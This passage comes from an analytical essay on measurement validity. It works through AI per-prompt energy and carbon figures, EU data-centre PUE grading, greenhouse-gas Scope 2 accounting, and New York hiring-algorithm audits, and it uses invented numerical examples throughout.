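carbon per request = (energy per request × carbon intensity of the electricity) + a share of the hardware's emissions

Carbon intensity is the weight of greenhouse gases that power stations emit per kilowatt-hour, converted into the amount of carbon dioxide with the same warming effect. The second part of the footprint is the emissions from making chips and servers, divided among the requests they handle. If making a server emits one tonne and the server answers 100 million requests before the company scraps it, each request's share is 0.01 grams. The total also depends on which activities the company counts, known as the measurement boundary.

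Elsworth, Huang and colleagues at Google (2025) applied the formula to the Gemini assistant in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*. They found that the median text prompt in May 2025 used 0.24 watt-hours, less than a television uses in nine seconds. AI chips used 0.14 watt-hours, the processors and memory of their host computers 0.06, spare machines kept ready for busy periods 0.02, and cooling and other building overhead 0.02. If they had counted only the chips in the most efficient tenth of data centres, they would have reported 0.10 watt-hours.

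Other published figures are hard to compare because their measurement boundaries differ. Elsworth and colleagues note that two methods gave results that differed by a factor of six for the same model, Llama 3.1. In June 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, put the average ChatGPT prompt at 0.34 watt-hours. He did not say what he had counted, so we cannot tell from his figure whether ChatGPT used more energy than Gemini.

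To convert energy to carbon, Google used market-based accounting, in which a company counts the emissions of the electricity it has contracted to buy, so buying clean power lowers its footprint. In location-based accounting, the company uses the average carbon intensity of the grids where it operates, whatever it has bought. Google's 2024 figures were 94 grams per kilowatt-hour for market-based accounting and 345 for location-based. The table applies both to the same 0.24 watt-hours.

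| Accounting method | Electricity | Hardware | Total per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market-based (94 g/kWh) | 0.023 g | 0.010 g | 0.033 g |
| Location-based (345 g/kWh) | 0.083 g | 0.010 g | 0.093 g |

Google published the first total, rounded to 0.03 grams. The second is nearly three times as high, although the machines and the electricity are the same. The 345 grams is an average over Google's data centres, so it does not describe any one local grid. If the prompt ran at a site on a grid with an intensity of 700 grams per kilowatt-hour, the total would be about 0.18 grams, and at 50 grams per kilowatt-hour it would be about 0.02 grams.

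The choice of carbon accounting method matters less for the trend. Google reported that the carbon footprint of the median prompt fell 44-fold in a year, and by the location-based method it would have fallen about 35-fold. Most of the improvement came from a 33-fold cut in energy per prompt, which does not depend on the accounting method.

### What the boundary leaves out

Google's measurement boundary excludes model training, data storage, the user's device and networks outside its data centres. Its water figure, 0.26 millilitres per prompt, includes the water used to cool the data centres but not the water that power stations consume to generate the data centres' electricity.

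Some of these exclusions have practical reasons. Google does not control other companies' networks or its users' phones. Training is hard to include because a company would have to divide the training emissions by the number of prompts the model will ever answer, which it does not know in advance. For example, if training emitted 1,000 tonnes and the model answered 100 billion prompts before the company retired it, training would add 0.01 grams to each prompt. If a better model replaced it after 10 billion prompts, training would add 0.1 grams to each, more than the whole location-based total in the table. Elsworth and colleagues leave training to later work.

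The figure is also a median, which limits what it means. Suppose that 90 of every 100 prompts use 0.24 watt-hours and the other 10 use 5. The median is 0.24, but the mean is about 0.72. Elsworth and colleagues chose the median because a few heavy prompts distort the mean. That choice makes sense if the construct is the energy of a typical prompt. But in this example, multiplying the median by the number of prompts gives only about a third of the chatbot's total energy use.

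A footprint can lose its meaning when it is reused in a new setting. *Agentic AI Sustainability Assessment for Supply Chain Document Insights* (2025), a study of software that reads business documents, assumes that each document takes 0.50 watt-hours, about twice as much as Google's median prompt, yet assigns it the same 0.03 grams of carbon as that prompt. That gives 150 grams a day for 5,000 documents. The study estimates energy use at 2.725 kilowatt-hours a day. That electricity alone would emit about 256 grams at Google's market-based carbon intensity and about 940 grams at its location-based one.

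Google's figure may accurately measure the median prompt and still be a bad estimate for these documents. Popham, Messick and Kane could all reject that inference on the arithmetic alone, before any company acts on it.

### A ratio that worsens when energy use falls

Data centre operators often report power usage effectiveness (PUE), which is a site's total energy use divided by the energy its computing equipment uses. Mereu (2026), in *EU's new data center rating has a green certificate loophole*, explains that a PUE of 1.0 would mean that all the energy went to computing and none to cooling or power conversion. Google's average is 1.09.

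The European Union plans to grade data centres on this ratio from A to G, much as it does household appliances. The March draft of the European Commission's *Annexes to the Delegated Act supplementing Directive (EU) 2023/1791* (2026) sets the upper limits at 1.15 for class A, 1.25 for B and 1.35 for C. The table applies these classes to an invented site that draws 1.2 megawatts, including 1.0 for computing. In each of the other rows, the operator replaces the servers and the overhead stays at 0.2 megawatts.

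| Servers | Computing | Total | PUE | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.0 MW | 1.2 MW | 1.20 | B |
| More efficient | 0.8 MW | 1.0 MW | 1.25 | B |
| More efficient still | 0.7 MW | 0.9 MW | 1.29 | C |
| Wasteful | 1.4 MW | 1.6 MW | 1.14 | A |

All four sites do the same work. The more efficient servers save 0.2 megawatts but worsen the ratio from 1.20 to 1.25, and a further saving drops the site below a B. The wasteful servers use 40 percent more power than the original ones, yet their site gets an A. In practice, servers that draw less power also give off less heat, so the overhead would fall somewhat too. If it fell in proportion, the ratio would stay at 1.20 and still not reflect the saving.

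None of this makes PUE an inaccurate measure of overhead relative to computing. The problem is reading it as a measure of how efficiently a site uses energy, because that construct includes the servers. Uptime Intelligence's *Draft EED delegated regulation sidesteps critical issues* (2026) criticizes the European draft on these grounds, since the draft does not address the efficiency of the computing equipment. Under Messick's rule, harm that results from this omission would count against reading the class as a measure of energy efficiency.

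The technology industry has a different objection. A statement from the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a lobby group, is titled *EU’s First-Ever Data Centre Rating Scheme Overlooks Engineering And Geographic Realities* (Peters, 2026). A data centre in Seville needs more cooling than the same building in Stockholm. If the grade should show how well the operator runs the site, the effect of the weather is construct-irrelevant variance. If it should show how much energy the site uses on overhead, the lower grade is correct, because hot weather is one reason the site uses more. The European Commission's *EU takes steps to rate and set minimum standards for data centres* (2026) gives one aim as making it easier to compare data centres in the same region. Sites in one region largely share a climate, so the objection is weak against that use. It is stronger if an investor compares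 the two sites and concludes that the Seville managers are worse.

### Water, money and moving away

Some consequences of using PUE reveal what it leaves out, such as water use. Evaporative cooling uses less electricity than air cooling, and Elsworth and colleagues write that Google's data centres often rely on water for this reason. Suppose a site with 1.0 megawatt of computing could have air cooling and a PUE of 1.30, or evaporative cooling and a PUE of 1.10. The second design would save 4,800 kilowatt-hours of electricity a day. At Google's average rate of 1.15 litres per kilowatt-hour of computing, it would also consume about 27,600 litres of water a day.

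If a regulator sets a target for PUE alone, operators have a reason to choose the second design, even in a dry region. Once the wells run low, the regulator may learn that PUE was a poor measure of "environmental performance". Under Messick's rule, this harm counts against interpreting PUE that way, because it comes from construct underrepresentation. If the regulator had read PUE only as a measure of overhead, the measure would be sound and the harm would be due to bad policy.

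The planned European label grades water separately from energy. Linklaters' *Sustainability labelling for European data centres* (2026), a law firm's account of the July draft, puts the worst water class, G, at more than 1.00 litre per kilowatt-hour. A site with Google's averages would therefore get an A for energy and a G for water. Its water figure might be even higher under the label's method, which counts all the fresh water that goes in, whereas Google subtracts the water it returns. Google's averages do not describe any one European site, and the company plans air cooling for new sites in places short of water. But the example shows how much two accurate grades for the same building can differ, which a single grade would hide.

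Other consequences do not affect the measurement. Linklaters expects the label to affect access to green finance, public contracts and the value of data centres. An operator with a G rating may pay more to borrow, get bad press or build its next site outside the EU. These effects matter to the operator and to any town that loses jobs as a result, but they do not change how much energy or water the site used. Mehrens's argument about the prostate test applies here almost unchanged, since what happens after an accurate reading cannot make it wrong.

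A national average can still mislead people when a data centre moves abroad. Suppose a country has two equally large data centres with PUEs of 1.1 and 1.7, and the second moves abroad. The national average improves from 1.4 to 1.1, although neither site has changed. Both averages are accurate, but it would be invalid for an official to conclude from them that the country's operators have become more efficient. On the use-centred view, the move also counts against the label if the Commission claims that grading cuts energy use, because the same computing now uses the same energy elsewhere.

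### The rebound effect

When a machine becomes more efficient, each use costs less, and people may use it more. Economists call the extra use the rebound effect. If a chatbot's energy use per request halves and people then send 1.5 times as many requests, total energy use falls by 25 percent instead of 50, so the rebound cancels half the saving. If they send 2.5 times as many, total energy use rises by 25 percent. Economists often call this stronger case the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who argued in 1865 that better steam engines would increase Britain's use of coal.

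The evidence for a rebound in AI is suggestive at most. Google cut the energy of its median prompt 33-fold between May 2024 and May 2025, and the company's electricity consumption grew from 2023 to 2024. But these figures cover different periods, and the second covers much more than one chatbot. For the chatbot's total energy to have risen, the number of prompts would have had to grow roughly 33-fold in the year, and Elsworth and colleagues do not publish prompt counts. Even such growth would not prove a rebound, since people might have sent more prompts because the answers got better or because Google put the assistant in more products.

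European figures have the same weakness. Mereu reports that the EU's data centres used 68 terawatt-hours in 2024 and could use 114 by 2030. The Commission wants to triple the bloc's capacity within five to seven years to support its plans for AI and digital independence, so some of the projected growth comes from policy rather than efficiency gains. To measure the rebound, researchers would have to estimate how much computing people would have wanted if efficiency had not improved.

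Any rebound would come first from the gain in efficiency, because cheaper computing would attract more use even if nobody had ever calculated a footprint. That part of the growth is an effect of the system, not a consequence of the metric.

The metric can contribute to greater use in two ways. First, it can give engineers a target. Google's staff want this, arguing that a comprehensive metric gives companies the right incentive to save energy. If the metric leads to savings and the savings lead to more use, the extra use is an indirect consequence of the metric. Second, the metric can reassure people. A user who reads that a prompt uses less energy than nine seconds of television may stop worrying and send more prompts. A company could test this without a theory of validity by showing the figure to some users and not to others, then comparing how much they use the chatbot.

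Neither route makes 0.24 watt-hours a bad measurement of the median prompt, but a per-prompt figure is a poor measure of AI's total burden because it omits the number of prompts. Someone who infers from the 33-fold improvement that the total burden is shrinking has made an error that growth in use could reveal, but that is again already visible in the formula.

The use-centred view requires more, because Elsworth and colleagues claim that optimising for such a metric "can drive substantial environmental improvements". They cite the fall in emissions per prompt, and the fall in Google's market-based electricity emissions from 2023 to 2024 despite growing consumption. The second claim depends heavily on the accounting method. Google's market-based intensity fell from 135 to 94 grams, so emissions would fall unless consumption grew by more than 44 percent. The location-based intensity fell only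 from 366 to 345 grams, so by that method emissions would rise if consumption grew by more than about 6 percent.

### Who is responsible for a tonne of carbon

Supporters of the unified view can accept that bad press does not alter a meter reading. Their best reply is that a published footprint also depends on boundaries, allocation rules and accounting conventions, which people choose partly for their consequences. Worland (2026), in *Carbon Accounting May Be the Most Important Climate Fight You've Never Heard*, describes the underlying question as who is responsible for each ton of emissions, and no instrument can determine that.

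The Greenhouse Gas Protocol, whose standards are among the most widely used for corporate emissions, is revising its rules for purchased electricity, known as Scope 2. The 2015 rules require a location-based figure and, where a company has the relevant contracts, a market-based one. For the market-based figure, companies buy certificates that each represent a quantity of clean power. According to One Stop ESG, a company can currently use certificates from June to cover consumption in December and report zero emissions for that electricity.

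In an invented example, a data centre uses 100 megawatt-hours by day and 100 by night, and buys certificates for 200 megawatt-hours of daytime solar power. At night the grid burns gas, which emits 400 grams per kilowatt-hour. With annual matching, the data centre reports zero emissions. With hourly matching, it would report 40 tonnes, all from the night. The location-based method uses the grid's average over the whole day, 300 grams per kilowatt-hour, and would give 60 tonnes. All three figures can be arithmetically correct.

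The Protocol proposed hourly matching for large companies, along with a rule that the clean power could plausibly be delivered to where the company uses electricity. GHG Protocol's *Scope 2 Public Consultation Feedback Summary* (2026) reports nearly 1,100 responses from 56 countries and low support for both proposals, especially among companies. Respondents disagreed about the construct the figure should measure. Many thought the market-based method already did its job because it reflects what a company buys, which requires no physical link to a power station. Others wanted the figure to better reflect when and where the company used electricity.

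They also disagree about consequences. Some argue that stricter rules would discourage companies from buying clean power and so weaken the method's effect on emissions. Others think that only stricter rules will make the purchases pay for new wind and solar farms. The Protocol's criteria for choosing between options include both the integrity of the figures and whether an option supports decisions that drive "ambitious global climate action", so the people who define a company's emissions consider what companies will do with the definition.

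This is stronger evidence for the unified view than Shepard's point that values shape the choice of a construct, because here the expected results of using the metric help determine what it measures. GHG Protocol's *Upcoming Scope 2 Public Consultation Hourly Matching and Deliverability* refers to use even in its account of accuracy. It says that accuracy matters because it lets people make decisions with reasonable assurance, and then explains accuracy as avoiding systematic over- or understatement.

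Mehrens could answer that doctors also choose which cancers to look for with treatment in mind, and that a test still either finds those cancers or misses them. Once the Protocol has fixed a rule, an auditor can check a company's figure against it without knowing whether the rule has helped the climate. Messick's own work also counts against the argument that looser matching is better because companies will buy more clean power. He did not accept that the good results of within-group norming made the adjusted scores valid. By the same reasoning, a larger market for certificates cannot make zero a better measure of the gas emissions from the data centre's night-time electricity. Zero may be a good measure of what the company bought, but that has to be argued from the construct.

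Some accounting conventions are wrong, whatever anyone values. Suppose a grid supplies 1,000 megawatt-hours, half from solar and half from gas, and the gas emits 200 tonnes. One company buys certificates for 200 megawatt-hours of the solar power and reports zero emissions. If the other customers apply the grid average of 200 grams per kilowatt-hour to their 800 megawatt-hours, they report 160 tonnes, and 40 tonnes go unreported. They should instead use the average of what remains after the company's claim, which the Protocol calls the residual mix. That is 250 grams per kilowatt-hour, which brings the total back to 200 tonnes. The Protocol's proposal would end this use of the grid average in market-based accounts, and many respondents supported it. Unlike fairness scores, emissions have a physical total that the accounts should add up to, which narrows the dispute even where it cannot end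 it.

In July 2026 the Protocol's standards board asked for further work on several market-based approaches that reflect different theories of how purchases help the climate. GHG Protocol (2026) adds that the electricity rules will become part of a joint corporate standard with the International Organization for Standardization. A public consultation is due in the second quarter of 2027 and the final text in the fourth quarter of 2028. The Protocol is also exploring separate statements for a company's physical emissions, its market-based emissions and the effects of its climate actions. It calls methods for estimating those effects "consequential accounting". Here "consequential" refers to how an action, such as financing a wind farm, changes emissions, and is unrelated to Messick's term, which would cover what follows from publishing the figure.

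Separate statements would suit the use-centred view because each figure would support its own claim. The data centre in the example could report 60 tonnes from its grid, describe its solar purchases, and estimate separately whether they had led anyone to build a solar farm.

Companies may have to disclose hourly figures before the Protocol finishes. Wright (2026), in *New climate standards could expose gaps in corporate '100% renewable' tariffs*, reports that new rules from the Science Based Targets initiative, which sets standards for corporate climate targets, will require major energy users to disclose how closely their consumption matches renewable generation hour by hour. Google already tracks clean energy hourly, according to Stauffer (2026), in *A smarter way to track and buy clean energy*.

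### What the EU requires companies to report

EU law requires data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing capacity to report their energy and water use to a European database. Mereu cites an unnamed Commission official who said that only half of the roughly 770 sites had done so this year. The sites that did not report may be the worst ones, as with New York's unpublished hiring audits.

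The Commission put forward its rating scheme on 21 September 2026. The Brussels Times' *EU eyes tighter control on data centre power as demand surges* (2026) reports that Parliament and the Council had two months to examine it before it could take effect, and that a first review should follow by the end of 2028. The July draft set 15 August 2027 as the deadline for the first labels. The Commission is consulting on mandatory minimum standards until 14 December 2026 and plans to propose them in the second quarter of 2027. Mereu lists the thresholds under discussion, including a PUE below 1.5 for existing sites by 2030 and below 1.3 for the design of new ones.

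Drafting the label involved the same kinds of choices as revising the Protocol. *EU delays data center sustainability label after heavy criticism* (Giordano and Pollet, 2026) reports that the Commission postponed the label in June amid a dispute over nuclear power. According to Linklaters, the July draft's solution is to show nuclear energy in separate indicators beside those for renewables. The draft also replaces drinking water with fresh water in the water ratio, so an operator who cools with river water may get a worse class without using more water. It lets operators deduct the energy they spend making waste heat usable, and it moves the meter for computing energy closer to the servers. Linklaters expects the meter change to improve PUE values, although a meter there should record slightly less computing energy, which by itself would worsen them.

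Mereu warns that a site running on coal or gas at night could pass as green by buying enough certificates over the year. In the July draft, the letter grades cover only PUE and water, while certificates count towards separate indicators. One of these requires no matching in time, and a stricter one requires time-matching and new generating capacity. A reader who compares the two indicators can see the difference, but PUE does not depend on the source of the electricity, so a site that runs entirely on coal could still earn an A for energy.

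The rules for AI models are looser. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document known or estimated energy consumption (Digital Watch, *EU consultation closes on AI energy measurement*). The Green Software Foundation objects that the Act does not require developers to measure carbon, ignores the manufacture of hardware, keeps the documents from the public and sets no standard method. *AI, Climate, and Regulation* (2024), a legal analysis, found that the Act also omits the energy used to answer users' requests, and proposed a reading that would include it.

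Enforcement has also run into trouble. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU lawmaker files complaint over AI Act's energy disclosure application*, reports that Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, complained to the European Ombudsman about the code of practice that puts the duty into effect. He argued that the code's exemption for missing energy data breaks the Act. The Ombudsman opened an inquiry and asked the Commission to respond to the concerns about energy reporting. By February 2026, the Commission had made the method for estimating energy consumption a lower priority, according to an internal document described by Bertuzzi (2026) in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation*. The Commission has since closed a consultation on how to measure energy use in training and operation, which may also lead to an energy label for AI.

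Until the Commission settles a method, two developers can both document their energy use honestly and still give figures that nobody can compare. In Google's paper, for example, the figure for the same prompt is 0.10 or 0.24 watt-hours, depending on the boundary and the choice of data centres.

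## Where the argument over-extends validity, and who must answer for consequences

An auditor who counted everything that follows from publishing a metric as part of its validity would not have to sort consequences, but would reach some conclusions that hardly anyone would accept if they applied the rule literally. Messick's passage on functional worth points toward this rule, as do the AI papers that define consequential validity as concern with all the consequences of measurement.

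### When every later effect counts

Suppose an auditor correctly tells three employers that the hiring program they all use selects women at 72 percent of the rate for men. The first has the vendor repair the program and interviews more women. The second interviews fewer men and the same number of women. The third drops the program and goes back to recruiters who favour men even more, so fewer women get interviews. If every effect of using a metric counts toward its validity, the same correct figure is valid for the first employer and invalid for the third because of what each chose to do next, and the auditor cannot know this on the day of the report.

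Causal distance is still a poor way to decide which consequences count, because officials publish such figures to influence choices. If a city promises that publication will get more women hired, the behaviour of the three employers is evidence about that promise, however many decisions come between publication and hiring. The objection is therefore a reason not to fault the auditor's figure, but the city is still responsible for its promise.

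Accurate findings can also hurt people. Suppose the vendor loses half its customers because of the audit and dismisses 40 staff. If that harm made the ratio invalid, a vendor could discredit an unfavourable audit by pointing to its own losses, and audits of the worst programs would be the least valid. Messick's rule about the source of harm and the matching rule in the *Standards* both prevent this, because the dismissals do not come from a flaw in the measure. The strong reading of Messick does not prevent it. Its supporters could answer that the jobs matter less than the interviews women gain, but then the validity of the ratio would depend partly on how easily the vendor's former staff find work.

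Some accurate figures should stay private. If two people from an ethnic group applied to a small firm and the firm selected one, the successful applicant could work out from a published selection rate of 50 percent that the other was rejected. The auditor can withhold the figure for that reason without calling it wrong.

Critics also object that if use matters, one score can be valid in one country and invalid in another. Suppose two regulators receive the same impact ratio for women. One uses it to decide which employers to inspect, which is reasonable. The other, in a country where most complaints concern age, uses it to certify that the program is fair to everybody, which is not reasonable. This difference seems paradoxical only if one thinks validity belongs to the number. Shepard quotes Cureton's 1951 remark that a test's validity may be high for one purpose, moderate for another and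 low for a third.

Differences between places can also be smaller than they look. Testers once concluded that every workplace needed its own study, because the same employment test predicted performance well in one workplace and badly in another. Later reviews that pooled many studies showed that, in some fields, much of this variation came from statistical artefacts such as small samples and unreliable measures of performance. An auditor who thinks that publishing ratios works in one city but not in another should rule out such artefacts.

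In practice, people can easily repeat a label without the conditions attached to it. A vendor can put "independently validated" on a web page without saying which conclusion the auditor validated, or for what use.

The last objection is that measuring a metric's consequences leads to a regress, because the measurement has consequences too. To learn whether published ratios help women, a city needs records of applicants' sex. Asking for this information may put some people off applying, and an employer may misuse the answers. To measure these effects, the city needs a survey, which may worry applicants further. The first step is realistic. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) warns that collecting more data to evaluate prediction tools brings social risks, especially in criminal justice and child welfare.

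Checking accuracy also leads to a regress. A doctor can check PSA readings against biopsies, but biopsies can miss tumours. Whether people are checking accuracy or consequences, they have to stop at some point, and Cronbach and Kane advise them to test the claims that matter most. They can also rely on research about similar tests, so an auditor need not rediscover score inflation for every new metric. Checking whether a conclusion holds for several existing outcome measures, such as re-arrest and failure to appear in court, costs less than collecting new data.

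This advice resolves the regress, but someone must still decide which claims matter most. A vendor will probably choose differently from an applicant the program rejected.

### What turns on the word

Shepard wants to keep use inside validity because courts and the public already rely on the word. She also values an official definition because specialists who depart from it have to say what they are leaving out. Cizek expects giving use a separate name to do more good. Over decades, testers have refined their methods for showing what scores mean, but they have no comparable guidelines for defending a use. He thinks putting both under one heading has let this gap persist. He accepts Kane's earlier warning that moving questions of use to another heading would mean rewriting much of the standard advice to testers, and compares this to Copernicus making textbooks out of date.

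Cizek and Shepard are both predicting how people will behave, and New York's hiring audits give reason to doubt that either definition of validity is enough to get consequences investigated. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) reports that the city's rule requires at least a comparison of outcomes by race and sex. An auditor who follows Cizek can call the resulting ratio valid and leave the question of its use to a separate inquiry that nobody has to conduct. An auditor who follows Shepard can refuse to call the ratio valid as a protection for applicants, but need not find out whether it protects them. Whichever definition an auditor uses, the law determines what anyone must investigate.

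The definition of "validity" matters more where an institution attaches a duty to the word. If a law allowed only "valid" hiring programs, the broad definition would require a vendor to support its claims about use before selling, and the narrow one would not. Legislators could get the same result with the narrow definition by also requiring a justification of use.

### Who supplies the evidence

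The *Standards* divide the work mainly between two parties. The test developer supplies evidence for the uses it recommends and warns against likely misuses. The test user judges that evidence in its own setting, and whoever decides to use the test must make sure someone examines its unintended consequences. In the kindergarten case, the developer must show that the scores reflect readiness skills, and the school district must evaluate its policy of turning children away. Two parties may be too few even in education. For a college admission test, *Rights and Responsibilities of Test Takers* lists at least three besides the student, including the publisher, the people who give the test and the colleges that use the results. It advises professionals to make clear who is responsible for what.

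An AI audit has more parties, and some of them have two roles. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) describes New York's law as the most developed audit mandate. Under that law, city officials specify the calculation, an auditor carries it out and an employer uses the program, which often comes from a vendor. The officials resemble test developers because they chose the metric. But the auditor is partly a developer too. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the rules let the auditor decide how to get access to the program, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. The auditor can also construct the test data in several ways, which may give very different results.

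The employer has two conflicting roles. Its program is scored, as a pupil is, but the employer also uses that score to decide whether to keep the program, as a school uses test scores to make decisions about pupils. A school can harm its pupils by misreading a test, but it has no stake in any particular pupil's mark, whereas an employer has a stake in its own ratio and controls the records behind it.

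Freiesleben and Zezulka describe a similar gap in machine learning. Most scientists use benchmarks that other people built, so they don't control many of the conditions their conclusions depend on. Freiesleben and Zezulka ask the builders to explain their design choices to users. In New York, that would mean officials telling auditors and employers what they think a ratio shows, as well as how to compute it.

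Evidence about an audited system also tends to come from separate studies, whose combined findings may not support a conclusion about the whole system. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, gives an invented legal example. One study finds that an AI model answers 90 percent of legal questions correctly when it receives the relevant texts. Another finds that lawyers catch 99 percent of the made-up citations in drafts from a legal research tool. These findings do not show that the finished memos are reliable. If the tool overlooks an essential precedent in a fifth of requests, and the lawyers do not check for missing cases, a fifth of the memos are defective even though both studies are correct.

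The same can happen in a hiring audit. Suppose an auditor finds that a program shortlists 60 percent of men and 54 percent of women, a ratio of 0.9. A study of other recruiters found that they invite half of the shortlisted candidates to interview, whatever their sex. Together, these results suggest that 30 percent of men and 27 percent of women get interviews, so the ratio is still 0.9. But this employer's recruiters, whom the study did not cover, invite half of the shortlisted men and only 35 percent of the shortlisted women, so the interview rates are 30 and 18.9 percent and the ratio is 0.63.

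Reynolds looks for such gaps by comparing five things at each join between studies: the system, the cases, the conditions, the outcome and the period. The two hiring studies differ at least in their conditions, because they involve different recruiters. Even a match on all five is not enough. For example, if recruiters trust one program's shortlists more than another's, an average over both programs will mislead an employer who uses only one. Sometimes it is simpler not to chain studies together. The employer could count its own interviews by sex, which would show the 0.63 directly, but not whether the program or the recruiters caused it.

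Reynolds divides the work according to who can observe what. A developer knows which version it tested, on what cases, and which later changes would make the results outdated. A company that uses the system knows its own cases, how its staff respond to the output and what happens afterwards. Outside evaluators can test both sides, but they cannot work out a company's internal procedures from a product name. If nobody can produce the evidence for a claim, Reynolds counts that as a defect in the argument itself.

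This division suits audits better than the one between developer and user, but it leaves open who must pay and who can compel disclosure. If whoever claims a benefit must support it with evidence, New York should find out whether its audits protect applicants. Employers have most of the records, so the city would need the power to demand them.

### Impact assessment as another home

Some of these questions could go into an algorithmic impact assessment, a document that describes the expected effects of an automated system and what its operators will do about them. *The "Collections as ML Data" Checklist for Machine Learning & Cultural Heritage* (2022) traces the idea to the environmental impact statements that construction projects must produce, in which the public and outside experts can take part. An algorithmic impact assessment can cover matters that fit awkwardly under validity, such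 as annotators' pay, the cost of an audit or harm from an accurate score. The people writing it can report a harm without first showing that a measurement flaw caused it.

An impact assessment process can also give someone authority to act on the findings. *A relationship and not a thing* (2022) describes proposals under which developers or operators would submit their assessments to a government agency, whereas Canada's version was a self-assessment tool for developers. This matters because a company that assesses itself can record a harm and leave the system unchanged. According to Iga Kozlowska's summary in *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 5)* (2021), Jacob Metcalf and colleagues argue that assessments need a forum able to compel developers to change their systems.

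Metcalf and colleagues also argue that impacts are only proxies for the harms people suffer, and that the people involved in an assessment help to construct the impacts it reports. *Assessing the Impact of Music Recommendation Diversity on Listeners* (2022), which cites this argument, lists these people as developers, decision-makers, organisations and, most importantly, the affected communities. Suppose an assessment form for hiring programs has fields for selection rates by race and sex. A gap between men and women then becomes an official impact, which a firm can measure and try to reduce. If the program also turns away older applicants, they suffer a harm that the form does not record. Had older applicants helped to write the form, it might have included age, and the same program would have had a different list of impacts.

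Validity therefore still matters when consequences are moved to impact assessment. If anyone reads the form as a full account of harm, the missing age question is construct underrepresentation. Using the form's numbers can also have consequences, since a firm may improve the impacts on the list while neglecting harms that are not on it. An assessment is a better place to decide what to do about the effects of a hiring program, but somebody still has to ask whether the assessment's measures reflect those effects.

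### One audit file under each position

Suppose an employer receives applications from 10,000 men and 10,000 women in a year. Its hiring program selects 4,000 of the men and 3,400 of the women, so the impact ratio is 0.34 / 0.40 = 0.85. An auditor reports this ratio and the program's electricity use, which is 1.5 kilowatt-hours per 1,000 applications, or 30 kilowatt-hours for the year. The city publishes both figures and promises that publication will improve women's chances of getting a job.

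The vendor then wants a better energy figure, so it makes the program read only the first page of each application. Energy use falls to 0.9 kilowatt-hours per 1,000 applications, which saves 12 kilowatt-hours a year. But the program now misses experience described on later pages, so it turns down 500 qualified applicants and selects 500 weaker ones of the same sexes in their place. The impact ratio therefore stays at 0.85.

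The table lists the evidence that could go into the file and the heading each position would put it under.

| Evidence | Who can supply it | Narrow view | Use-centred view | Unified view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection counts by sex; meter readings and what they cover | Employer; vendor or whoever runs its servers | Validity | Validity | Validity |
| Whether the program can tell good applicants from bad, if anyone calls it fair | Auditor, with applications from the employer | Validity of that inference | Validity | Validity |
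| Whether women's chances improve after publication | City, using employers' records | Justification of use | Validity, because the city promised it | Validity |
| How fairly the employer's recruiters choose without the program | Employer | Justification of use | Validity, if somebody claims that the program is fairer | Validity, as an alternative to compare |
| The 500 qualified applicants turned down | Employer and vendor | Justification of use | Validity, if the vendor promised equally good selection | Strong reading: validity; restricted reading: social policy |
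| The price of the audit | Whoever pays for it | Justification of use | Kane: validity; Shepard: a separate matter | Validity, under utility |

The first two rows are the same in every file, and the third differs only in its heading, as long as everyone finishes the work. Cizek and Shepard would both want the city to compare women's chances before and after publication, using the same employers' records. If the study found no improvement, Cizek would call the use unjustified and Shepard would call the claim about that use invalid, but the city would have the same reason to change its policy.

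The heading matters more while the work is unfinished. On both views, the auditor can call the ratio a valid comparison of selection rates on the first day. On the use-centred view, however, the city cannot call the ratio valid for improving women's chances until it has perhaps a year of records. A reader who sees only the word "valid" on the narrow file may assume that somebody has already checked whether using the ratio improves women's chances. If the city never pays for the study, the two files will keep giving readers different impressions.

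The files also differ if the city publishes the figures but promises nothing. The use-centred file is then short, since there is no claimed benefit to test. Cizek's file still has a section on whether the employer should use the ratio to decide about keeping the program. He would not expect every kind of evidence each time, but the recruiters' record clearly belongs in that section. In this case, the narrow definition of validity calls for more evidence overall. Shepard could reply that an employer who keeps the program because of its ratio is implicitly claiming that the program is good enough, and that this claim needs evidence too. That would make the two files more alike, but only if somebody notices the employer's unwritten claim.

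The case of the 500 applicants shows most clearly how the positions differ. Both published figures are accurate, but neither measures the quality of selection. On the narrow view and on the restricted reading of Messick, the figures remain valid, and whoever decides how to use them is responsible for the harm. On the use-centred view, the verdict depends on what the vendor advertised. The applicants' rejections refute a claim of the same selection with less energy, but not a claim of lower energy use alone.

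On the strong reading, the harm counts against using the energy figure to influence vendors, even though the meter was accurate. The person who validates the figure would then have to investigate hiring decisions. An energy specialist has neither the applications nor the skill to judge them, whereas the employer can compare the applications with the program's choices. The harm is real, but on the strong reading the wrong person is responsible for finding it. Under Cizek's scheme, responsibility falls to the employer, who decides whether to keep the program. On the use-centred view, it falls to the vendor if the vendor made the promise.

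The positions also differ in how much effort should go into measuring energy use. Suppose the auditor left out cooling and spare machines, and the true total is 60 kilowatt-hours a year instead of 30. The percentage error is large, but it would hardly affect any decision this employer faces. Following Kane's advice, the auditor would state what the figure covers and spend the remaining budget on the ratio and the quality of selection. If a government used the same figure to choose a program for 50 million applications a year, the error would be 75,000 kilowatt-hours, and a better measurement might be worth paying for.
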